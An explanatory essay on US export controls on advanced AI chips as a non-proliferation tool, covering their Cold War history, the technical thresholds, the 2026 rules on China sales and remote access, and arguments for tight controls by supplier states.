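# Export Controls on AI Chips as a Non-Proliferation Tool, and Who Should Set Them

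## What export controls on AI chips are and where they come from

Export controls on AI chips require a government's permission to send the most powerful chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The United States introduced the main controls, aimed at China, on October 7, 2022, and has revised them several times since. American officials justify them on the grounds that advanced chips can help an army or a police state speed up weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. Supporters often describe the controls as non-proliferation, the policy of stopping dangerous weapons, and the means of making them, from spreading to more states or groups. Critics answer that most buyers use these chips for peaceful purposes, and that the affected countries had no part in writing the rules.

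### Licences, lists and dual-use items

Governments individually review only a minority of exports, which they identify mainly by publishing a control list. The list describes sensitive goods, software and know-how by their technical properties, such as the precision of a machine tool or the speed of a computer. An exporter whose product matches an entry checks whether the destination requires a licence, the government's permission for the sale, and applies for one if it does. Officials may grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. They can also require a licence for an unlisted item if it is going to a forbidden use, such as a missile program, or to a company they distrust. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, does most of this work.

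BIS deals mainly with dual-use items, which are goods or technologies with both civilian and military uses. Jet engines and computers are long-standing examples. According to *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, government research projects fostered satellite navigation, but private industry now drives fields such as AI and quantum computing. A control on an AI chip therefore affects a large commercial market in which military customers are a minority.

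Export controls differ in principle from sanctions. According to a 2026 backgrounder from SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, export controls traditionally apply to every recipient and serve shared security aims, while sanctions single out one state or buyer to change a specific behavior. The American chip rules have features of both. They single out particular countries, as sanctions do, but their stated aim is to withhold a capability rather than to extract a concession. However, SIPRI notes that the Trump administration has also used export controls as leverage in trade talks with China.

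### The four regimes

One country's export control does little if the buyer can get the same thing from another country. Supplier states, those that make or control a sensitive technology, have therefore coordinated their lists of controlled items. Since the 1970s they have done so mainly through four groups, known as the multilateral export control regimes.

| Regime | Founded | What it covers |
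|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear materials, equipment and technology |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Items useful for chemical and biological weapons |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to carry weapons of mass destruction, and related dual-use items |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and related dual-use items, including some computing technology |

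These dates come from SIPRI. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023) puts the start of the Nuclear Suppliers Group a year earlier.

All four regimes are informal. Members agree on guidelines and common lists by consensus, so any one of them can block a change. Each member then writes these into its own law and decides its own licence applications. The members include geopolitical rivals. Russia belongs to every regime except the Australia Group. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 2000s and applied to the other three, but those applications stalled because members doubted its record on proliferation. India and Mexico once distrusted the regimes as a barrier to advanced technology, but each later joined one or more of them.

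The regimes generally list items because of what the items are, not which countries might buy them. Wassenaar's founding document, which Wolf and Weinstein quote in *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed* (2023), says the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states" and will not interfere with genuine civil trade. A member can still refuse a licence to a country it distrusts.

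### Computers under control

Controls on computers are older than any of these groups. In November 1949, shortly after the first Soviet atomic test, the United States and its West European allies agreed on the framework for the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It began work in January 1950 and closed on March 31, 1994. At its largest, it had 17 members, including most of NATO, Japan and Australia.

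CoCom's controls targeted named adversaries, the Soviet bloc and China. A member government that wanted to sell them an embargoed item had to request an exception at the weekly meeting in Paris, where any other member could veto it. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) found that computers made up 63 percent of the value of approved exceptions in 1977. U.S. firms, which led the world in computers, generated about half of all requests, while U.S. officials objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom turned down that year.

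From the Korean War until 1957, a separate committee, ChinCom, administered restrictions on China that were at times tighter than those on the Soviet Union. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry observe that Chinese policy discussion of today's chip rules tends to refer back to ChinCom, which they describe as a punitive embargo, more than to the long technological contest with Moscow.

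The first international attempt to control supercomputers expressly for non-proliferation came in 1984, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The United States and Japan, then the two major makers, agreed to coordinate sales to third countries, including non-communist ones that CoCom did not cover. They worried that fast machines would help countries design nuclear weapons and missiles. In 1991 the two governments tightened the terms. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned*, a buyer in a country of concern, such as one that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would have to accept constant monitoring by security staff, audits of what the machine did, and limits on who could use it and which programs they could run.

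CoCom lost its purpose when the Cold War ended. Wassenaar, which started in 1996, took over the coordination of dual-use lists but dropped the veto and the list of adversaries. A member may sell a listed item as long as it notifies the others. The United States still distinguished between countries in its own rules, and from 1996 it sorted them into four tiers for computer exports. Exports to close allies needed no licence, while exports to states such as Iran and North Korea were likely to be refused. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in a tier between these, with a lower limit on computer speed for military buyers than for civilian ones.

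The United States repeatedly raised the speed above which computers needed an export licence, because ordinary desktop machines kept getting faster. In 1992 the threshold was 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), the same speed that had defined a supercomputer in the 1991 deal with Japan. By 1994 it was 1,500. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced an increase from 28,000 to 190,000, to match a change in the Wassenaar list. Most new desktop machines in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 threshold.

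*High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a joint American and Russian paper, anticipated how hard it would be to control mass-market chips. Builders could by then assemble fast machines from microprocessors that manufacturers produced in runs of 100,000 or more and sold well beyond the CoCom countries. Hundreds of these chips could fit in a suitcase. Custom components were easier to control because they were produced in smaller numbers, sold through narrower channels and had no easy substitute.

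### The chips AI needs, and who makes them

Advanced AI once again depends on a component that is hard to replace. Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers over and over, and most of that work is multiplying enormous grids of numbers. A general-purpose processor handles relatively few of these multiplications at once. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first developed for drawing images on screens, performs thousands at once, and the versions made for AI have extra circuits for this arithmetic. Those circuits sit idle unless data reaches them quickly, so manufacturers surround the processor with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips with very fast connections. Developers of leading models link tens of thousands of these processors in a data center. Ordinary chips could run the same calculations, but they would take so long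 and use so much electricity that no leading developer tries. This processing power is usually called compute.

Making the chips is slow and extremely expensive. A manufacturer coats a thin silicon wafer, projects a pattern onto it with ultraviolet light, etches the pattern to form billions of switches, and cuts the wafer into chips. According to *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, each chip takes up to two months and thousands of steps to make, in plants that cost billions of dollars, with individual machines that cost more than $100 million.

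Few firms can do any one part of making AI chips at the highest level. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and AMD and Google design others. All three are American, and none owns a plant that makes the chips. TSMC, whose most advanced factories are in Taiwan, makes the great majority of them. To print the finest patterns, TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. American and Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment. High-bandwidth memory comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

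The supply of advanced AI chips depends on five places, all with close security ties to Washington. In 2022, according to the journal note, the United States made only 12 percent of the world's semiconductors and none of the most advanced. Yet every high-end chip depended in some way on American designs, software or machinery, which gave American officials influence over factories in other countries.

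### October 2022

The United States had been moving toward broader export controls for some years. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the executive branch to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" that were not on the lists kept by the multilateral export control regimes. In August 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed authority over a wide range of foreign-made goods bound for the Chinese company Huawei if they were produced with American technology or equipment. In September 2022, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan dropped the old goal of staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors, saying that in technologies such as advanced chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

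The October 7 rule followed three weeks later. It restricted China's access to the most advanced chips, the software for designing them and the equipment for making them. It also applied to foreign manufacturers that used American technology, and it required Americans to obtain a licence before helping to produce advanced chips in China. Wolf (2024), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, explains that older controls might cover the radiation-hardened chip inside a missile, and that the new ones also cover the supercomputer that helps to design the missile, the chips inside that supercomputer, the tools that make those chips, and the American engineers who keep the tools running.

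Much of this rule had precedents. CoCom had also named its adversaries, and the United States had long kept a national control list stricter than its allies'. But the rule departed sharply from the system of the 1990s. It targeted China, whereas the regimes' lists had been neutral between countries. SIPRI says the Biden administration's China controls in general often covered more than the regimes had agreed to control. The United States also acted alone, without waiting for agreement at Wassenaar, where Russia was by then obstructing consensus. Japan and the Netherlands adopted controls on some chipmaking equipment in the summer of 2023, but they did not follow the United States in restricting services by their own citizens or unlisted goods for advanced Chinese chip plants.

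People disagree about whether AI chip controls should be called "non-proliferation". Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official who defends the controls on national security grounds, uses "classical" only for controls on items with an identifiable link to a weapon, and puts the chip rules in a separate "strategic" category. Most people at the export control conferences Wolf attends abroad don't see the security case, and Wolf reports comments such as "GPUs are for games and datacenters". By the classical test they have a point, since GPUs are no more closely linked to missiles than to weather forecasting. Anyone who calls the chip rules non-proliferation therefore has to argue either that large amounts of compute are themselves a means of making weapons, or that the most capable AI is itself dangerous enough to keep from spreading.

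There are four positions on the rules. Some people think the few states that supply the technology should keep the controls tight while their lead lasts, because chips are one of the few ingredients of advanced AI that a government can physically withhold. Others would sell chips more widely, so that the world builds on American technology and China has less reason to develop a replacement. Defenders of recipient states, the countries that must get the technology from abroad, argue that these states have a right to use science and technology for peaceful purposes, and object to denying the technology to whole nations. A fourth group accepts that some controls are necessary but wants more countries to help set them.

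## How the American chip rules work and who writes them

The chip controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers for all dual-use items. Suppose a server maker in Taiwan wants to sell 1,000 Nvidia H100s, an AI chip introduced in 2022, to a company with a data center in Malaysia. Neither firm is American, and the chips will never enter the United States. The seller may still need a US licence, depending on the chips' speed and origin, the destination, who owns the buyer and who will use the chips.

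### Measuring the chip

The seller first looks for the chip on the American control list, where the entry for advanced AI chips depends mainly on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations the chip does per second, multiplied by the number of binary digits (bits) in the numbers it handles. The main server version of the H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it does twice as many operations, so the result is the same. BIS does not use Nvidia's higher advertised figure of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations, which assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros.

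A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is on the list, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. The threshold dates from October 2022, and Nvidia's older A100 exceeds it only slightly, at 4,992. At first BIS controlled a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by slowing the connections on its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, which still did 16-bit arithmetic at full speed.

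A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and added a measure called performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without it, a buyer could link many small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now gets the same treatment as an H100 if its density is at least 5.92. A second, less strict tier begins at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

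Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368, only 32 points below the second tier. Its silicon covers about 814 square millimeters, the same as the H100's, so its density is 2.9, compared with 19.4 for the H100. The H20's TPP is 15 percent of the H100's, but it reads from memory faster, at 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350. Memory speed, which TPP does not measure, often limits how quickly a trained model can answer its users. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it would still need a licence to send the H20 to China. Such letters let BIS impose a requirement on a single company without publishing a rule.

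### Foreign-made chips

TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan, and American law applies to it there under the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule the United States claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment. The version for AI chips has a product test and a production test. The H100 meets the product test because it is on the control list. It meets the production test if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it is made in a factory where a major piece of equipment is such a product. In practice every leading AI chip passes. The seller in Taiwan must then follow much the same rules as if it were exporting the chips from California.

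The AI version of the rule now applies to shipments anywhere in the world. BIS kept this worldwide reach in November 2026, even though it repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for licensing chip sales worldwide that the government never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) identifies the decision to keep the worldwide reach as a major development.

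A foreign company that ignores the rule risks criminal fines of up to $1 million, and individuals risk up to 20 years in prison. American prosecutors may struggle to reach a small trader abroad. The United States has much more influence over a company such as TSMC, because it can cut off access to machines, parts and software that TSMC can't replace.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the same legal device beyond chips, to more foreign-made chipmaking machines and to goods bound for certain Chinese chip plants. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor* (2024), the rule also added eight entries to the control list and revised eight more, with high-bandwidth memory among the items covered. The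 bureau exempted machines from a group of countries that includes Japan and the Netherlands, which already had their own controls. A supplier state can therefore keep its companies outside part of the American system by adopting similar rules, an option not open to a country that only buys chips.

### The destination, the owner and the user

The seller next checks the destination. Under the 2023 rule, exporters needed a licence to send listed chips to the arms-embargoed countries and to two other groups, which included much of the Middle East and Central Asia. Malaysia was in none of these groups, so until November 2026 an exporter ordinarily needed no licence to sell 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian-owned company with no suspicious customers.

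A seller needs a licence when the buyer or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, has its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet group therefore counts as Chinese, however many holding companies stand in between. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the arms-embargoed group includes more than 20 countries, among them China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan.

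The status of the parent test has not always been clear. BIS's announcement in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule left companies unsure which of the rule's provisions still applied, including some that restated older guidance. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that sales to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent required a licence, wherever that company was located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have been able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips abroad without licences for as long as 18 months, but that Trump administration officials disputed whether a gap had ever existed.

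Ownership also matters for the Entity List, the government's list of foreign companies and institutions that need a licence for American goods they could otherwise buy freely. A listed company could get around this by ordering through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended the rule on November 10, 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end after November 9, 2026 unless the government renewed it. The main chip rule of November 2026, which came a week after that date, lists neither a renewal nor a revival among its changes, so the status of the affiliates rule is uncertain. The parent test for AI chips does not depend on the affiliates rule. It is based on where a company's top owner has its headquarters,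 so it applies even to a Chinese firm that is on no list.

Finally, the seller has to consider how the chips will be used. Certain weapons, military and intelligence uses require a licence even if the chip, the country and the buyer would not. The obligation usually depends on "knowledge", which the regulations define to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness when a seller deliberately avoids finding out.

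### How officials decide on a licence

An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS. Under a 1995 executive order, BIS sends applications to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee. Its chair, a Commerce official, decides after hearing the other members and does not have to follow the majority. A department that objects can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a board of cabinet members, and finally to the president. The senior committee and the board decide by majority vote. The order requires applications to be resolved or sent to the president within 90 days.

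A policy published in advance guides officials' decisions on licence applications. Under a presumption of denial, they expect to refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they judge each sale without that expectation. BIS can change the controls substantially by moving a group of chips from one policy to the other, as it did in January 2026, without altering the list or the licence requirement.

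### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. It moved license applications for certain chips for customers in China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory chips, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bureau gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

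| Chip | TPP (approximate) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Under both January 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The figures come from the manufacturers' specifications. The TPP limit is less than 1 percent above the MI325X's TPP and more than four times the 4,800 at which a chip first goes on the list. The bandwidth limit closes the gap that the H20 exposed.

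The exporter has to meet several conditions before officials will consider the sale on these terms. The most unusual one limits the computing power that goes to China and Macau in a given model of chip to half of what American customers have received in that model since it went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to customers in the United States, it could ask to send up to 300,000 to China, and the allowance would grow with American sales. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, cannot qualify because it has no American sales. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for the American market.

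An independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before export to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The lab must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal. It may test a sample it chooses instead of every chip. BIS can disqualify a lab at any time and for any reason. The policy covers only exports from the United States, and a direct shipment from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. Since TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, they have to cross the Pacific to be tested and cross it again to reach China.

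The remaining conditions concern the customer. The exporter must describe the Chinese data center's physical security and its procedures for screening clients. It must name any remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. It must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and that no military or blacklisted user will access them remotely. If the data center rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the data center won't pass on the finished models to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

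Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. A lab in the United States can measure a chip, and Nvidia's American sales are on record. But the Chinese customer provides the information about remote users, through the exporter, and the screening takes place in China. BIS has committed to routinely confirming the relevant certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", but does not specify them. It expected the policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

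The policy appears to be still in force in December 2026, since neither the November rule's list of its main changes nor Morrison Foerster's summary includes a repeal of it. The policy does not oblige BIS to approve anything, so officials could stop all sales to China without changing its text.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

These rules applied to the movement of chips, so they did not cover a Chinese company that rented chips in another country. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion. In it, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, a view it confirmed in 2014. A Chinese company barred from buying H100s could therefore lawfully rent thousands of them in Malaysia, as long as it avoided military and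 other forbidden uses.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, narrowed the gap when it took effect on November 19, 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that will supply "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is. The rule attaches this condition to the export of the chips and does not declare that renting one is an export. It applies to data centers in every foreign country, including close allies. Officials review applications case by case.

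"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. The 1,000 H100s in the invented order total 15.8 million TPP, so the seller would need a licence if the Malaysian buyer planned to rent all of them to a Chinese company. If the buyer planned to rent out only 700, the seller would not need a licence under this rule. Operators must count data centers together if they share resources and work as one. A firm that offered a Chinese customer 400 H100s in each of two such sites would exceed the limit, with a total of 12.7 million TPP.

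The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. On 760 such chips, the same work would take about five months. The threshold therefore leaves room to train a model that was impressive two years ago, though a developer trying to compete with the leading models in 2026 would need far more chips. A customer could perhaps rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators. That might be enough to run a finished model, since the work splits easily into separate jobs, but it would be a poor way to train a large one.

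The control also applies after chips are delivered. If a data center buys chips for local customers and later begins to supply a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change. Morrison Foerster adds that this holds even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original purchase. The control also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers, whatever share of the server's value they represent.

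Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027. If they continue without a licence, they "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily take back chips that a company bought lawfully, but a data center that can't buy the next generation will soon lose customers. Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable. A separate 30-day allowance covers certain shipments that were already on their way.

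Companies may keep renting chips for one large commercial use, recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. BIS exempts these systems because it considers that they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption depends on what the software does, so a data center operator has to know something about its client's work as well as who the client is.

The second main part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, on the grounds that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", the movement of chips to a forbidden buyer or place. The invented sale therefore needs a licence even if the Malaysian company has no Chinese owner and no Chinese customers. The requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States,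 so an American cloud company in Malaysia can be exempt while a Malaysian competitor is not. The exemption depends on the exporter filing reports, which are due monthly, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

The rule also affects chips that do not yet exist. Chip factories already had to presume that an advanced chip they made for an outside designer was a controlled AI chip, unless certain facts showed otherwise. BIS has now removed some ways to rebut that presumption for designers in countries that need a licence. When BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, it also dropped the control-list entry for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), which it had never enforced. As a result, American policy focuses almost entirely on hardware.

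The January and November rules fit together oddly, as a few sales of H200s show.

| Sale of H200s | Licence needed? | How officials begin |
|---|---|---|
| To a company in China, from the United States, with every certification | Yes | Case by case |
| To the same company, directly from Taiwan | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| To the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | Presumption of denial |
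| To a German data center that will rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese company | Yes | Case by case |
| To an American company's data center in Malaysia, with no customers from embargoed countries | No, if the exporter files reports | Not applicable |

A Chinese company has a better chance of getting H200s for a building in Shenzhen than for one in Malaysia. For non-proliferation, one would expect the reverse, since American officials can arrange inspections more easily in Malaysia than in China, and the Chinese army would have more difficulty seizing chips there. The testing and the volume cap account for part of the difference, but BIS could have required both for Malaysia too. The November rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exported.

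### Who writes the rules

Congress gave the president broad authority over dual-use exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally drafts the regulations, and other departments comment before publication. But in November 2026, the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) disclosed that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, had written the rule and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

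The reason for this is not clear from the announcement. Treasury runs most American financial sanctions, and its secretary led trade talks with China in 2025, so its involvement brings the chip rules closer to sanctions and trade bargaining. BIS still has to carry out the rule, and its staff answer questions about it and process the applications. The commerce secretary may add countries to the five after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

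People outside the government usually first see a chip rule when it is finished. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed regulation, invite comments and consider them before it takes effect. The 2018 act exempts export controls from this procedure and from the law companies usually use to challenge regulations in court, though they can still sue on some narrower grounds. The January rule took effect on the day it was published, with no comment period. The government also did not analyze the rule's effect on small businesses, and did not have to, since it was not required to invite comments.

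The November rule was an "interim final" rule, which is binding at once but open to revision. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect, so data centers with Chinese customers must prepare for the February deadline before they know whether BIS will change anything. One reason to act quickly is that buyers who learned of a coming restriction could stockpile chips before it arrived, but this is a weaker reason for not consulting on the details. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the 12,000,000 threshold and the method of adding up linked sites, and officials could have asked about either without revealing when a rule would come.

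Comments submitted after BIS issues a rule do have some influence. BIS also invited them on the October 2022 rule and issued its major revision a year later. The commenters tend to be companies that can pay lawyers to study a 132-page document, and their trade associations.

Industry also has a more regular channel through BIS's technical advisory committees, where company representatives and government officials advise on matters such as which specifications to control and whether foreign suppliers offer the same product. Members need a secret-level security clearance, which in practice keeps foreign citizens out. The government needs the companies' advice because engineers at chip firms understand better than most officials which chips a threshold will cover, but the same firms gain or lose billions of dollars depending on where the threshold is set.

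Recipient states have no formal role at any of these stages. A foreign government can submit a comment through the public website, with the same standing as a company or a private citizen. It has no seat on the committees that review licences and no right to notice before the United States adds its country to a list. Export control law also gives countries no equivalent of the petition for removal that a company on the Entity List can file.

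*Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for its choice of the five countries. Some of that evidence may come from intelligence or open investigations, which would be a reason not to publish it. But without it, a government that wanted to get its country off the list would have trouble knowing what to fix. The rule also includes a warning to governments that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the American system.

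The 2018 act states that the United States should coordinate its controls with the multilateral regimes, and that controls are most effective when other suppliers share them. It lets the president decide how to coordinate. Countries that mainly buy chips have had to rely on diplomacy, sometimes successfully. The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Eighteen months later it formally repealed the rule in the same document that imposed the new licence requirements on Malaysia, Brazil and the other three countries.

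## The case for tight controls set by a few supplier states

Supporters of tight chip controls believe that advanced AI will shape the next major war and may enable small groups to kill on a mass scale. In their view, a few friendly governments control the supply of chips, the one ingredient of advanced AI that can't be sent over the internet. They think these governments should restrict chip exports while they still can, and see nothing wrong with leaving the buyers' governments out of the decision.

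### From chips to dangerous capabilities

Developers improve AI with better algorithms, more data, skilled staff and more compute. Algorithms leak, anyone can copy data, and staff change employers. But chips are physical objects that go out of date within a few years, and companies in the United States and a few allied places supply nearly all the best ones. Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that developers need chips both to train a model and to run it for users. A company short of chips has to do less of one to do more of the other.

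Chinese developers have supplied some of the best evidence for this view. In January 2026, at a summit hosted by Tsinghua University, Alibaba's top AI scientist said there was at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of the shortage of compute. Alibaba wants more chips, so it has a reason to stress the shortage, but companies are usually reluctant to predict that they will lose. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls the lack of chips the "central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI".

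Supporters of tight controls worry about the number of chips sold as much as their speed. Khawam reports that the cap in the January 2026 rule would still let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-class chips. That is about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in the whole year.

The link from compute to military power is harder to establish. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, describes the Chinese army's plans in a 2025 comment to BIS, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The army writes of "intelligentized warfare", in which AI would coordinate precision strikes on an enemy's command posts before the enemy could deploy its forces. The army also uses AI for logistics, military hospitals and simulated battles for officers with no combat experience.

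Much military AI doesn't need a giant data center. Most of the drones in Ukraine carry cheap commercial chips far below the American thresholds, so Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, exaggerated when he said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that all the fighting in Ukraine, Russia and Iran now depends on advanced AI chips. The controls mainly affect the largest models, so the military case for controls depends on those models becoming decisive, for example in planning operations or breaking into an enemy's networks.

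Few supporters expect to withhold such capabilities forever. As chips and algorithms improve, any given capability requires less hardware, and a determined state will eventually have enough. The controls can delay that point, and the value of the delay depends on whether governments use it to repair vulnerable networks, prepare defences against engineered diseases or negotiate limits.

### Military-civil fusion

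Export controls ordinarily distinguish between buyers, so a hospital can buy a machine that a missile factory can't. Supporters of tight controls say this can't work in China because of military-civil fusion, a national policy of moving technology, people and money between civilian firms and the armed forces. They also point to China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges companies to cooperate with the state's intelligence work. They argue that if the army can use any company's computers, chips sold to any civilian buyer could serve military purposes.

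FDD goes further and claims that the policy "will ensure the rapid weaponization of any private-sector innovation". That outcome isn't certain, because Chinese officials fail to carry out many of their policies. The evidence on particular buyers is also disputed. The US Defense Department lists Tencent, one of the most likely customers for American chips, as a "Chinese Military Company", a label Tencent rejects. Nvidia has said that the Chinese military hasn't bought its chips, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

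Supporters of tight controls only need to show that nobody outside China could tell whether chips had been diverted, not that diversion happens every time. Khawam cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS, who found "significant verification challenges" in the promises the January rule requires from Chinese customers, because a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside the country. Chris McGuire, a White House official under President Biden, concludes that the only sensible policy is to sell China no AI chips.

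The argument from military-civil fusion bases the decision on the user's country rather than on the user, and other governments have similar powers. The US Defense Production Act, for instance, lets the president order private companies to put defence contracts ahead of their other customers. Supporters would answer that American companies can fight their government in court and that, in any case, the United States isn't worried about its own army. The second answer is the important one. Military-civil fusion explains why a Chinese customer's promise is weak assurance, but Washington demands assurance in the first place because it regards China as a likely opponent in a war.

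### Terrorists and other small groups

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats rival states and terrorists as separate problems. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. For rival states, they rely mainly on deterrence, in which each power would hold back from seeking dominance through AI because it would expect the others to sabotage the project. They reserve the word "nonproliferation" for keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors such as terrorists.

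Some supporters of tight controls fear that AI will replace expertise. A group that wanted to make a lethal virus or shut down a power grid has usually needed trained specialists, who are hard to recruit and easy to notice. A capable enough model could guide amateurs through the work. These supporters propose three defences. Governments would track every high-end AI chip, much as they account for nuclear material. Developers would guard their model weights against theft, and would train and monitor their models to make sure they refuse to help with such attacks.

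This version of the argument supports tracking where chips are, whoever owns them, but gives little support to a ban on sales to China. The Chinese government has as much to fear from a homemade plague as the American government does, and the paper cites the Cold War, when rival powers cooperated to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

It also has a gap, because terrorists can run a leading model without having to train one. A copy of the weights will run on a handful of chips, whereas the November 2026 rule on renting starts at the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish their weights for anyone to download. Supporters can reply that chip controls act earlier, by limiting how many organisations can build such a model and so leaving governments fewer to watch. That helps only if the remaining organisations keep their most dangerous models private. American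 rules do little to make them do so, since BIS has dropped its control on exporting weights.

### Why the deciding group should be small

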